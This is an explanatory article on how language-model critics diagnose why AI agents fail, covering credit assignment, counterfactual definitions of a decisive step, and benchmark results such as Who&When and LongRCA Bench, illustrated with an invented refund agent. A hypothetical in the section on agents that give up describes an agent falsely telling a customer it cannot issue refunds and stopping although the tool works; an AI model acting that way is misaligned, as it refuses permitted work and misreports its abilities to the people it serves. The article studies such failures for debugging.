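# When language models explain why an agent failed: invented causes, misplaced credit, and how to check a diagnosis

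## Agents, critics and the credit assignment problem

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by taking a series of actions with tools, such as a web browser, a database or a payment system, and reading the results. Agents write software, look things up and handle customers' requests. They also fail, often in ways that nobody notices until the end of a long run. Reading the record of a run takes a person a long time, so many developers and researchers ask a second language model, called a critic, what went wrong. The critic's answer is a post-hoc explanation, an account of why a run failed that is written once the failure is known. These explanations usually sound sensible, but they may be wrong. Checking them involves credit assignment, one of the oldest problems in machine learning, which means working out how much each step of a run contributed to the result.

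### How an agent runs and how a run fails

Agents work in a loop. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of agent systems, write one turn of the loop in symbols. At step *t* the agent receives an observation *x*ₜ, draws whatever seems relevant from its memory *m*ₜ, reasons, plans and chooses an action *u*ₜ. A tool carries out the action and returns a result *o*ₜ. All of this then goes into memory:

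*m*ₜ₊₁ = ψ(*m*ₜ, *h*ₜ), where *h*ₜ = (*x*ₜ, *u*ₜ, *o*ₜ)

and ψ stands for the system's rule for updating its memory. For anyone diagnosing a failure this is the important line. A bad action or a misleading result can become raw material for the steps that follow, so an agent can reason without a slip from step 3 onwards and still fail because of something it picked up at step 2.

A trajectory is the full record of one run, with every action and observation in order. Engineers also call it a transcript, trace or log. It often includes the agent's written reasoning, which *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) counts as part of each step.

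The outcome is whether the finished run passed an objective check of the task. A good check does not rely on what the agent claims to have done. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that tells the user it has booked a flight. The outcome there depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. The guide also warns that agents behave differently from one run to the next, so an agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on another. A single failure therefore does not show that the agent cannot do the task.

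### A made-up example: the refund agent

The following case is made up, and small enough to keep in one's head. A shop uses an agent to handle refunds. A customer writes in, and the agent takes six steps:

1. It reads the customer's ticket.
2. It opens last year's refund policy.
3. It looks up the order, which came to 200 euros.
4. It calculates 15 percent of 200 euros, which is 30 euros.
5. It issues a refund of 30 euros.
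6. It e-mails the customer.

The current policy gives 10 percent, so the customer should have received 20 euros. A program compares the payment with the current policy and marks the run as a failure.

Even here, the verdict depends on what the check covers. Anthropic's guide outlines an evaluation for a refund agent that includes a test of whether the ticket is marked resolved and the refund processed. The agent above would pass that test, since it did process a refund. Only a check that compares the refund with the correct amount would catch the extra 10 euros.

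The shop now gives a critic the six steps and the correct refund, 20 euros, and asks what went wrong. The critic reports that the agent made an arithmetic mistake at step 4.

The agent's arithmetic was correct, since 15 percent of 200 is 30. The critic has produced an invented cause, meaning a stated cause that the trajectory does not support or that made no difference to the outcome. Both are true here, because the record contains no arithmetic mistake and redoing the sum would give 30 euros again. The failure began at step 2, with the wrong document. Step 4 is easy to blame because the wrong amount first appears there, and a reader who already knows that the answer should be 20 will stop at the first 30.

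### Why people ask a critic at all

Real trajectories are harder to read than one with six steps. For *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) interviewed five Microsoft developers who had built systems in which several agents work together. The developers would save every message between the agents in one text file and read it after the run. A single task could produce 50 to 100 messages or more, and some were hard to interpret even alone, such as the output of a script that an agent had written for itself.

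The researchers also give figures for two failed runs, both on tasks from the easiest level of their benchmark. In one, the agents had to find out how many at-bats the New York Yankee with the most walks in the 1977 regular season had that year. They took 71 messages and 6,368 words to reach a wrong answer. In the other, they took 90 messages and 7,230 words to wrongly answer a question about the birthplaces of American presidents.

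Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, had three experts annotate 184 failures by hand, naming the responsible agent, the step at which it went wrong and the reason. This task is known as failure attribution. It took the experts 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure. The task is difficult partly because the log alone may not be enough. If an agent searched the web and did not find a fact it needed, the annotator had to visit the same pages to learn whether the fact was missing or the agent had overlooked it. This labour led Zhang and colleagues to ask whether language models could take over the job.

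Agents are harder to debug than ordinary software, which often stops with an error message at the point where it breaks. An agent can fail without an error message. Huo and colleagues point out that in a run of 50 to 200 steps, a wrong decision at step 7 may become visible only at step 50, after many later decisions have been based on it.

The outcome does not help much in the search either, because it is only a pass or a fail. The check on the refund agent returns "fail" for a payment of 30 euros, and it would return the same if the agent had paid nothing or 3,000 euros.

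### The credit assignment problem, in 1961 and now

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, described the credit assignment problem in 1961, when researchers were studying learning machines that played checkers and chess. A game ends in a clear result, but the machine makes a vast number of internal decisions along the way. The problem is to work out which of those decisions deserve credit for a win.

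One could divide the credit equally, so that if a million decisions went into a game, each would get a millionth. Minsky granted that this works in special cases where the decisions are independent enough of one another, but thought that machines of that kind were correspondingly weak at solving problems. His example was a program by a researcher named Friedberg that tried to learn to write other programs. It generated random programs of 64 instructions, and whenever one worked, it made each of that program's instructions more likely to appear again in the same place. The method learned some extremely simple tasks, but it took roughly a thousand times longer than pure chance would have.

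Minsky traced part of this failure to credit assignment. Instructions work in groups, and a scheme that rewards them one at a time doesn't account for that. He preferred an approach he took from Allen Newell, another pioneer of the field, which breaks the task into goals and subgoals so that a single game provides many small evaluations instead of one large one.

Language-model agents face the same problem over longer runs. Developers now train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task, receives a reward and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, Chenchen Zhang (2026) puts a typical agent's run at 10 to more than 100 turns and 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more (a token is a word or a piece of one). In one set-up where agents repaired real software, the average run took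 about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. The agent receives one reward, at the end of the run. Some common training methods spread it evenly over the whole run, so when the run fails, a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it.

In the refund case, *R* is the outcome and *c*₁ to *c*₆ are the credit or blame due to the six steps. The shop needs all six values, but the check gives only *R*. Setting each value equal to *R* would blame the agent as much for reading the ticket as for opening the wrong policy. More runs of the same task would help to separate the effects of the steps.

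In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called this way of learning "sucking supervision through a straw". His complaint applies to successes too. An agent that tries three wrong approaches before finding the answer is rewarded for the wrong approaches as well. Karpathy said a person would never learn like that; after solving a problem, people review which parts of their work went well and which did not.

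### What a written explanation would have to get right

A critic seems to offer that kind of review. The outcome check returns only one bit, but a critic can write a paragraph about which step went wrong, why, and what the agent should have done instead.

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) gives an example in which a model has to find a route across a small grid with obstacles. The model first answers, wrongly, that no route exists. After receiving an expert critique pointing out that the move down to square (1,1) is allowed, it correctly answers "right, down, down, down". A score of zero would have shown that the first answer was wrong, but not where the mistake was.

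The critique was useful because it was true, but each part of an explanation can be false independently of the others. The step it blames must have made a difference to the outcome. The usual target is the decisive step, roughly the earliest step whose correction alone would have turned the failure into a success. In the refund run that is step 2, but the check catches the error in the payment, which the agent makes at step 5. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a handbook for people who operate such systems, warns against blaming the last visible error because a failure may not have begun where it shows up.

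A critic can name the right step but give the wrong reason. Suppose the critic had named step 2 but claimed that the agent misread "10 percent" as "15 percent". The shop would then look for a reading problem, when the agent had actually read the wrong document correctly. The handbook also observes that a single trace, however complete, may support several causal explanations. The six lines above don't show whether the agent passed over the current policy or the shop's search tool never returned it. Both explanations place the failure at the same step, but they call for different repairs.

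Huo and colleagues note that the advice in a diagnosis can be too vague to help the agent on a second attempt, or too specific to apply to related failures. For example, "Be more careful with refunds" is too vague. "Refund 20 euros on this order" would fix this run but wouldn't help the agent with the next customer. "Open the policy now in force before calculating" is better, provided the agent has a way to find that policy.

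The wording of an explanation doesn't guarantee any of this. In Zhang's survey, a judge's assessment of a step counts as a proxy for that step's real effect until someone calibrates it against suitable evidence, such as what happens when the agent acts differently at that point. The complaint about step 4 is false, even though it is clear, specific and easy to act on.

### Where people use these explanations

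The most familiar use of these explanations is debugging by people. A developer reads the explanation and changes the agent's instructions, a tool or a document. If the shop believes the critic, it gives the agent a calculator, but the next customer still receives 15 percent. The developer can at least check the sum in the log.

Explanations are also used in evaluations, the tests companies and public bodies use to measure what agents can do. The British AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* says that the institute mostly reports average pass rates, which can hide important detail, and that its tests generate thousands of transcripts, each dozens of pages long. A person or a program has to read them, because a low score may not be the agent's fault. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42 percent on the CORE-Bench benchmark. A researcher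 then found, among other faults, that the grading rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". After the test was fixed and the model was run in a less restrictive program, it scored 95 percent.

A critic can also help determine the score. Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several components, because a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund has done better than one that fails immediately. If a language model awards the partial credit, the score depends on its judgement of which steps went well. *Transect* (2026), which proposes a more rigorous way to analyse long evaluations, cautions that models used to read transcripts can overstate their confidence, and that human reviewers may then read too much into the models' output.

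The third use is feedback for learning, where there may be no human reader. An agent can use the explanation to try the task again, or keep a written account of its own failure, called a reflection, for later attempts. Developers can also use the critic's verdict in training. *My FAULT* (2026) describes a method that turns a judge's written diagnosis into penalties for single steps. In one failed run of 30 steps, about 82 percent of the penalty fell on the step that the judge had picked as decisive. The method therefore depends on the judge picking the right step. If the refund critic were the judge, the method would penalize the agent for a correct calculation at step 4 and not for opening last year's policy.

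## Deciding what will count as the cause

A judge can identify the step that caused a failure only if someone has defined what counts as the cause. People can interpret "What went wrong?" differently and all answer correctly. In the refund run, one person might say that the agent opened an old policy, another that it paid without checking the date, and a third that 30 euros is the wrong amount.

### The decisive step

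Much of the research on failure attribution uses a definition that Zhang and colleagues published with Who&When, their collection of annotated failures. Write τ for the trajectory of a run and Z(τ) for its outcome, with 1 for failure and 0 for success. Take one mistaken action, at step *t*, and replace it with a correct one. Everything before step *t* stays as it was. Call the resulting run τ⁽ᵗ⁾. The mistake is a decisive error if the original run failed and the changed run succeeds. A run may contain several decisive errors, so Zhang and colleagues take the earliest:

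*t*\* = min { *t* : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 }

Step *t*\* is the decisive step. Where several agents work together, the responsible agent is the one that acted at that step.

Suppose the agent in the refund run had opened the current policy at step 2. It would then have read 10 percent, calculated 20 euros, paid that amount and passed the check. Step 1 contained no mistake, so step 2 is the decisive step. But the agent would also have passed if it had paid 20 euros at step 5, whatever its calculation gave. Step 2 counts as decisive only because the definition picks the earliest step where one change would have saved the run. Choosing the earliest step is a convention, though a sensible one, because it traces the wrong amount back to the wrong document.

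*ReCast* (2026) restates the definition to require that the corrective action be feasible. It is debatable whether paying 20 euros at step 5 was feasible, since nothing the agent had read mentioned 20 euros. The paper also points out that naming one step as the cause does not mean the other steps were free of error.

### Four other questions a critic may be answering

A critic without a definition of the cause may look for something else. To distinguish the possible answers, suppose that at step 1 the refund agent first opened another customer's ticket, noticed the mistake, and switched to the right one. Suppose also that the shop cannot take back a payment.

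| Target | Question | Answer in the refund run |
|---|---|---|
| First error | Where did the agent first do anything wrong? | Step 1, the other customer's ticket |
| Decisive step | What is the earliest step whose correction alone would have saved the run? | Step 2, the old policy |
| Visible failure | Where does the wrong result first appear? | Step 4, the 30 euros |
| Point of no return | After which step could the agent no longer reach the goal? | Step 5, the payment |
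| Best single correction | Where would one correction succeed most often? | Step 5, an order to pay 20 euros |

The last row may look odd because the most reliable repair of this run, an order to pay 20 euros, wouldn't help the agent handle the next customer. The order is the most reliable because it leaves the agent no more steps in which to make a mistake, while a correction at step 2 leaves three.

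These targets lie apart in real runs too. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, took failed runs of an agent that repairs software, restored the situation after a given step and let the same agent continue from there many times. The share of continuations that succeed is an estimate of *V*(*h*ₜ), the agent's chance of success given its history *h*ₜ up to step *t*. The loss at step *t* is then

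Δₜ = *V*(*h*ₜ₋₁) − *V*(*h*ₜ).

If the environment is not random, this loss is also what the agent would gain on average by replacing the action it took with a new choice of its own. Choosing the step with the largest loss is therefore a version of choosing the best single correction, where the agent supplies the correction. Shen and colleagues call this step the "decisive step", but Zhang and colleagues use the term differently. Shen and colleagues define the point of no return as the first step from which they can say, with 95 percent confidence, that the agent's chance of success stays at or below 15 percent.

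Across 47 failed runs, the point of no return came a median of six steps after the largest drop in the agent's chance of success. In one run, the agent searched for a file at step 6 and turned to the wrong part of the program. Nine of 32 continuations from before that step succeeded, but none of the 32 from after it did, even though a file search hardly looks like a mistake. Conversely, when Shen and colleagues asked several language models to mark the first mistake in each run and tested 95 of the marked steps, the agent's chance of success did not drop at 64 of them.

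Small changes in how the cause is defined can change which step counts as the cause. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) defines the critical failure as the first "unrecoverable" one, but its annotation procedure describes it as the earliest failure from which the agent "does not recover". The refund agent did not recover from its error at step 2, though it could have at any time before it paid. A critic could reasonably choose step 5 under the first wording and step 2 under the second.

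### Who finishes the run after the correction

The definition depends on what would have happened after a correction, but an agent that behaves randomly may succeed on one rerun and fail on the next. Suppose the refund agent gets each of steps 3, 4 and 5 right 95 percent of the time. After a perfect correction at step 2, it would succeed with probability 0.95³, or about 0.86, so about one rerun in seven would fail even though the correction was right.

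*Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001) describes the philosopher David Lewis's proposal for cases involving chance, in which an effect depends on a cause if the effect would have been much less likely without it. By this definition, a step matters to a failure if correcting it makes failure much less likely. Whoever applies the definition has to decide how large a reduction counts as "much". They also need to know how often the agent would have succeeded with its original action in place, since the agent might sometimes notice the date on the old policy by itself.

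The chance also depends on who takes the remaining steps. Zhang and colleagues write that the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness", which amounts to a perfect continuation. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) replaces the original action with an ideal one, then lets the same agents continue as they normally would. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a method that needs no ideal action because it resamples the step from the same agent and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts.

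If a perfect continuation is taken literally, correcting the first mistake will save any run whose task was possible to begin with. If the slip with the other customer's ticket were corrected and everything afterwards went perfectly, the customer would receive 20 euros. Step 1 would then be the decisive step, even though the slip had no effect, and the definition would reduce to "first error of any kind". Zhang and colleagues probably intend something narrower, in which later steps change only as far as the correction requires, but their formula does not include that restriction. Letting the same agent continue avoids the problem, because it would still open the old policy with step 1 corrected.

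The answer then depends on the agent. Shen and colleagues repeated their study with a smaller model that solved 34 percent of tasks, compared with 68 percent for the first, and found that restarting helped it less. The answer also depends on how many steps the agent has left. When they gave the first agent its full allowance of steps after each restart, instead of only the steps remaining, the largest loss stayed within three steps of its old position in only six of ten runs.

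For debugging, the same agent should continue, since the shop wants to know what would help the agent it has. A perfect continuation is better for judging whether the task was still achievable. Many methods do neither. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) point out in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that the judge in *Who Broke the System?* only reasons about the log and never carries out the correction that its definition describes.

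### An agent that gives up

Suppose the refund agent opens the current policy, calculates a refund of 20 euros, and then tells the customer that it cannot issue refunds and stops, even though the payment tool works. Stopping is the decisive step. No earlier step made failure unavoidable, because the agent could still have issued the refund until it stopped. Replacing that step with the payment would make the run pass, but the same agent might give up again if the correction only told it to keep going.

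This answer treats something the agent failed to do as a cause. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl formally define when one event actually caused another, and their definition allows for omissions. In their example, a doctor forgets to treat a patient on Monday, and that omission is a cause of the patient still being sick on Tuesday. Ninety-nine other doctors in the hospital didn't treat him either, but their omissions count as causes only if whoever builds the model includes them.

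An agent leaves countless things undone at every step, so we also need to limit which omissions count as causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a gardener who fails to water someone's flowers. The Queen did not water them either, but many people blame only the gardener, who was supposed to. An omission is a useful diagnosis when the task or the agent's instructions called for the missing action. The log must also record stopping as a step, or the critic will have no step to blame for the omission.

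### Two errors that are each fatal

Now suppose the agent opens the old policy at step 2 and, at step 5, also pays the money into another customer's account. Correct the policy alone and 20 euros go to the wrong person. Correct the account alone and the right person gets 30 euros. If the agent repeats whichever error remains, no single correction saves the run, so the set in the definition is empty and there is no decisive step. *Who Broke the System?* states this limit openly. (A perfect continuation hides the problem, since it repairs the account along with everything else after step 2.)

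Philosophers call this pattern overdetermination. In a standard example, lightning strikes a dry forest while an arsonist drops a match. Either alone would have burned the forest down, so removing only one would not have prevented the fire. Halpern and Pearl nevertheless count each as a cause, because each would have made the difference if the other had been absent. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) instead counts the two together as the cause and each as part of it. The later definition is more useful for repairing an agent because it implies that the shop should fix both errors.

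Feng, Miao and colleagues (2026) put a similar idea into practice in *Tracing the Cascade*. Their system corrects one or more false claims in a failed run, lets the agent continue, and certifies the corrected claims as the root cause if the answer comes out right. It certified a root cause for 65 of 141 failures on questions about proteins. A certified group of claims may still include one that did no harm. Halpern's definition excludes such claims by requiring that no smaller group would be enough.

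In the opposite case, the failure needs both errors. Say the payment tool asks the agent to confirm the policy's date, and the agent confirms it without looking. Correcting either step would have prevented the wrong payment, so both are causes, and a critic that must name one needs a rule for choosing. These rules differ, so two critics can agree on every fact of a run and still name different steps. Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest step. In *DeFA* (2026), a language model compares how directly each step explains the failure and how good the evidence is. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) prompts its model to prefer the first point that blocks recovery over the earliest deviation. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) favours the step that introduced an error over steps that carried it forward or exposed it.

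### Errors that never reached the outcome

Agents repair many of their own mistakes. Barke and colleagues had annotators mark every failure in a run before choosing the critical one, and the annotators found 295 failures in 44 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system of several cooperating agents. Barke and colleagues also dispute a label in Who&When, because the system recovered from the marked error by switching from its web-browsing agent to its file-reading agent. The run became unrecoverable only later, after an error involving a made-up file path. The prompts in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) guard against blaming a repaired error by requiring the critic to quote evidence on whether a later step fixed the error and whether an unbroken causal path leads from it to the failure.

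Sometimes a second error prevents the first from affecting the outcome. Suppose the agent opens the old policy, ignores it, makes up a rate of 25 percent and pays 50 euros. It would have made up the same rate even if it had opened the current policy. If it hadn't made up a rate, it would have used the old policy and paid 30 euros. Correcting either error alone would not have made the run succeed, just as with the wrong policy and the wrong account, but here only the made-up rate produced the payment.

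This is called pre-emption. In the usual example, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. To tell the two throws apart, Halpern and Pearl include in their model whose rock hit the bottle. In Halpern's later version, we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit and consider what would have happened if Suzy had not thrown. The bottle would have survived, so her throw is the cause.

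For the refund agent, the fact to hold fixed is that the calculation never used the old policy's rate. The amount shows this, since 50 euros is 25 percent of 200. A bare "fail" would not show it, so the critic needs the details of the wrong result as well as the verdict. The shop should also repair the policy search, because the agent may well use what the search returns on the next run.

### Faults outside the agent

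If the shop's document store contains only last year's policy, the agent cannot open the current one, and nothing it could have done at step 2 would have helped. A critic restricted to the agent's actions will still name one of them as the cause. ReCast, for instance, considers only the model's actions as candidate causes.

Halpern and Pearl's account explains this error, because in their models only what the modeller treats as a variable can be a cause. If oxygen is part of the fixed background, it cannot be a cause of a forest fire. Likewise, a document store not on the list of candidates cannot be the cause of a failed refund.

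Barke and colleagues do have categories for such faults, including unreachable services, blocks by safety rules, requests for which the agent has no tool, and requests that leave out necessary information. Missing information accounted for a third of 39 failures on retail customer-service tasks. *MemAudit* (2026), which describes tests of agents' long-term memory, goes further by having a model examine the task before anyone blames the system. If the task could not plausibly have brought out the information the test looks for, the task's design counts as the cause of the low score.

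Repeated failure alone does not establish such a fault. In the main study by Shen and colleagues, the agent failed all eight attempts at 28 of 150 tasks. The researchers treat tasks with so little chance of success as having nothing to locate, which is reasonable for that agent, though a stronger one might have solved them.

### What to settle before asking

The right choice of what to count as the cause depends on how the diagnosis will be used. Someone who wants to stop hopeless runs early needs to find the point of no return, while someone who wants to repair the agent usually needs the decisive step. Defining the decisive step also requires specifying who finishes the run after that step is corrected, how many steps remain, and how much more often the run must then succeed for the step to count as decisive.

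Another choice is the unit of blame, which may be an agent, a step, a single claim within a step, or something outside the agents. Logs do not divide runs uniformly. In one set of runs that Barke and colleagues annotated, from a system that investigates faults in cloud services, each step contained eight smaller ones on average, so a developer given only the step number would still have a lot to search through.

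The asker must also decide whether the critic may answer that there was no single cause. In 30 of the 47 failures that Shen and colleagues measured, the agent's chances of success fell over several steps, and no step accounted for half of the loss. Even their full procedure, with hundreds of continuations per run, identified the exact step of largest loss in only 28 percent of simulated trials. When the loss is spread over several steps, a critic that has to name one will give a more precise answer than the facts support.

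There can also be several good answers because analysts disagree about how the agent should have approached the task. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure for which two analysts blame different steps, because one expects the agents to search the web first and the other accepts starting with code. Kim and colleagues therefore ask for a set of steps, with a reason for each. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* assigns degrees of responsibility when causes are shared, so a voter for the winner is less responsible for an 11–0 victory than for a 6–5 one.

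For the refund agent, a usable question would be: "What is the earliest action that, if corrected, would lead this same agent to pay the right customer 20 euros in at least eight of ten reruns? If no single action would, name the smallest group of actions that would. If correcting the agent's actions would not be enough, say whether the fault lies in the documents, the tools or the check. If there is too little in the record to tell, say so."

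## Asking a model for the cause and scoring its answer

Researchers usually test how well a critic finds the cause of a failure by collecting failed runs, deciding which step was decisive in each, and counting how often the critic names the same step. Critics did badly on Who&When, the first benchmark of this kind, when it appeared in 2025. Their scores have since risen a great deal, but a score also depends on how the researchers chose the right answers. A rule that ignores what happened in the run can sometimes score higher than a critic that reads it.

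### Three ways of asking

Zhang and colleagues tried three procedures, each of which ends with the name of an agent and the number of a step.

The simplest method is to show the critic the whole record at once. For the refund run, the critic reads all six steps and names one as the cause of the failure.

Alternatively, the critic can read the record one step at a time, check each new step for a mistake, and stop at the first step it flags. In the refund run, it would have to flag step 2 after seeing only a ticket and last year's policy. If it doesn't, it may well stop at step 4, where the 30 euros appear. Because this procedure looks for the first mistake of any kind, it can also stop at a mistake the agent later repaired.

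In the last procedure, the critic reads the whole record and says whether the decisive mistake is in the first half or the second. It then gets only the half it chose and chooses again, until one step is left. A record of 128 steps takes seven questions. The critic cannot undo a wrong choice, though. If it chooses steps 4 to 6 of the refund run, it can no longer pick step 2.

### The 2025 results

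The failures in Who&When come from 127 systems. A program called CaptainAgent built 126 of them by assembling a team of agents for each question, and their runs have at most ten steps. The other system, Magentic-One, was designed by hand and contributed 58 failed runs of 5 to 130 steps. All the tasks come from GAIA and AssistantBench, two collections of questions that call for web searches and other tools.

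The three experts who labelled the failures were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their own answers. They discussed the doubtful cases until they agreed, then checked one another's work. The labels are therefore the experts' conclusions from reading the logs.

Zhang and colleagues report a best accuracy of 53.5 percent for naming the agent, by reading the whole record, and 14.2 percent for naming the step, by going one step at a time. The table gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o in percent. Where a cell has two figures, the critic knew the correct answer to the task for the first but not for the second.

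| Way of asking | Agent, average | Step, CaptainAgent teams | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole record at once | 53.5 | 12.5 / 13.5 | 5.3 / 3.5 |
| One step at a time | 32.1 | 25.5 / 15.3 | 7.0 / 8.8 |
| Halving the record | 40.5 | 24.0 / 16.6 | 6.9 / 6.9 |
| Random choice | 20.6 | 19.1 | 4.2 |

A critic that read the whole record found the step that caused the failure no more often than a random choice would. Zhang and colleagues think language models have trouble picking one detail out of a long text, and their results by length fit this. On Magentic-One runs of 93 to 130 steps, all three procedures almost never found the step. Giving the critic the correct answer to the task usually helped.

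On the Magentic-One runs, the critic that read everything came within five steps of the labeled step 43.1 percent of the time, which may be close enough for a developer who will read that part of the log anyway. All three procedures also correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often responsible for failures, so even these critics could have helped a developer decide which agent to work on first.

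Step accuracy on Magentic-One also rose, to 12.3 percent, when the critic chose an agent from the whole record and then checked only that agent's steps one by one. This combined procedure used 149,177 tokens, compared with 17,106 for a single reading of the whole record.

### Where the scores stand now

A newer model by itself makes a large difference to these results. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on all 184 Who&When failures, using the three original procedures and two later ones. With these five methods, the model named the exact step in 30.4 to 36.4 percent of cases. GPT-4o's best results from 2025, weighted the same way, come to about 14 percent without the task's answer and 20 percent with it. Zhang, Feng and colleagues' own method, the sixth they tested, reached 41.8 percent.

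Other methods score higher still on one half of the collection or the other. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) lists published results for both halves. The highest on the CaptainAgent teams is 51.6 percent, from RAFFLES, a system in which evaluators send a judge's proposals back for revision. RAFFLES scored 27.6 percent on Magentic-One.

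The strongest figure on Magentic-One comes from a method that scores steps without asking a critic anything. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) feed the run to a small language model and examine the numbers it computes internally. They use a collection of other failed runs to find the main directions in which these numbers vary from step to step. Most steps in a failed run are ordinary, so these directions mostly describe ordinary behaviour. A step that fits a chosen group of these directions poorly gets a high error score *S*.

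That score alone tends to point too late in the run, because the error messages and retries that follow a mistake look worse than the mistake itself. The method therefore passes some of the later steps' scores back to the steps they depend on:

*S̃*ᵢ = *S*ᵢ + γ*B*ᵢ

Here *B*ᵢ is a weighted average of the scores of the steps after step *i*. The weights come from the model's attention, which roughly indicates how much the model draws on one piece of text when processing another. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much to pass back.

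Without access to the tasks' answers, the method found the labelled step in 47.6 percent of the CaptainAgent runs and 34.5 percent of the Magentic-One runs. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested it on half of each group, so the Magentic-One figure is about 10 of 29 runs. *ReCast*, which describes another method that reads a model's internal states, reports gains of 5.65 and 9.19 percentage points on the two groups over the best competitor it tested.

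The two methods that read internal states return only a step number, so a developer still has to work out what went wrong at that step or ask a critic to explain it.

### Failures with a planted cause

Expert labels are expensive, so some researchers produce failures whose cause they know in advance. According to *ReCast*, AgenTracer did this by changing steps in failed runs and rerunning them to find out which change mattered, and by planting faults in other runs. It then used the labelled failures to train a model with 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, to find the faulty step.

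On the CaptainAgent teams, this model scored 42.9 percent when given the task's answer and 37.3 percent without it, according to the list by Naagarajan and Streif. It scored 20.7 percent on Magentic-One. It did better than much larger models without such training. A fully automatic process produced the 2,500 labelled runs in the model's training data, and Yeonjun In and colleagues doubt that such a process can label complicated failures reliably.

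*Who&When Pro* (2026) describes a much larger collection, with 12,326 failures drawn from 26 benchmarks and covering three types of data. Its builders take a successful run, replay the beginning exactly, and then plant a fault. An agent starting afresh might make its own mistake before the planted one, but the replayed beginning has already led to success once, so the planted fault very likely caused the failure.

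It is less clear that planted faults resemble the mistakes agents make by themselves. An inserted fault may stand out from the surrounding text, and these runs have few steps to search. According to a comparison in *LongRCA Bench*, they average 7.5 steps, and people reviewed only 100 of the runs.

### Very long runs

For LongRCA Bench, Zhang, Feng and colleagues collected 1,140 runs that failed naturally in software repair, terminal work, travel planning, customer service and web browsing. The runs average 156 steps, and half continue for at least 48 steps after the step that the annotators blamed. The annotators, 22 graduate students in computer science, typically spent 30 to 40 minutes on each run.

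With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the critic, the labelled step was found in 7.6 percent of runs by reading the whole record, 5.3 percent by going step by step, and 3.4 percent by halving. The best existing method reached 13.2 percent. The researchers' own method, which first gathers suspicious steps and then compares them with the instructions the agents had received, reached 24.1 percent. A stronger critic, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, did somewhat better. On a sample of 200 runs, it found the step 17 percent of the time from the whole record and 30 percent with the researchers' method.

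One of the travel runs shows how hard these answers are to score. A customer wanted a three-day trip for at most 1,200 dollars. The accommodation agent read a nightly price of 317 dollars as the price for two nights. Later agents checked the budget several times, and one even corrected a different sum, but none noticed the mistake. Lodging actually cost 634 dollars and flights cost 596, so the trip came to 1,230 dollars before food.

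The agent had noted down several lodgings in steps 73 to 77 and made the same mistake about each. The label is step 73, the first of these notes. But the agents chose the lodging in step 74, and the log doesn't show that this note depended on the one before. A critic that named step 74 would be marked wrong. The program that marked the run as failed had reported breaches of common sense and had never run its budget test. The price mistake was real and serious, but nobody knows whether correcting it would have made the run succeed.

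The annotators often disagreed too. For 294 of the runs, at least two people had answered independently before any discussion. They named the same step in 40.3 percent of comparisons, and their answers were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1 percent. Given this disagreement, a critic's score of 24 or 30 percent looks less poor.

The scores for naming the responsible agent look worse. A model that read the whole record named the right agent in 26.2 percent of runs, and the best existing method did so in 27.5 percent. Zhang, Feng and colleagues also tried a rule that ignores the record and always names the agent most often at fault in that type of task. It was right 40.3 percent of the time. The rule has an unfair advantage because its frequencies come from the same runs it is tested on, but a critic that reads 156 steps should still beat it. The researchers' own method did beat it, naming the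 right agent in 51.1 percent of runs.

### Always naming the last step

Naagarajan and Streif examined positional baselines, rules that always name the first, middle or last step regardless of what happened there.

They tested these rules on runs in which agents serve airline or shop customers. A run succeeds if it leaves the database in the right state. To label a failed run, a program checks after each step whether the correct changes to the database would still lead to the right final state. It labels the first step after which they would not. Naagarajan and Streif call this the decisive step, but it corresponds to the point of no return in the previous section.

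Most of the agents never reached such a point. They stopped, often after passing the customer to a human. Naagarajan and Streif call these failures omissions and label them where the agent gave up, which is nearly always the end of the run.

In the three groups of runs with the most omissions, the rule of always naming the last step was right 67, 88 and 96 percent of the time. GPT-4o, acting as a critic, did worse on all three. Some of the rule's success is trivial, because 14 of the 34 runs in the group where it scored 88 percent have only one step.

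In a larger set of 596 failures, the program could verify a point of no return in only 66, or 11.1 percent. The share was 36.4 percent for the airline and 2.3 percent for the shop. Naagarajan and Streif then scored the rules on 38 verified failures to see how well they worked without the convention about giving up. The best positional rule was right 44.2 percent of the time, compared with 42.5 percent for a random guess. Guessing does so well because the runs are very short. The sample is small, but it supports their explanation that the rule had scored highly because of how they labelled the omissions.

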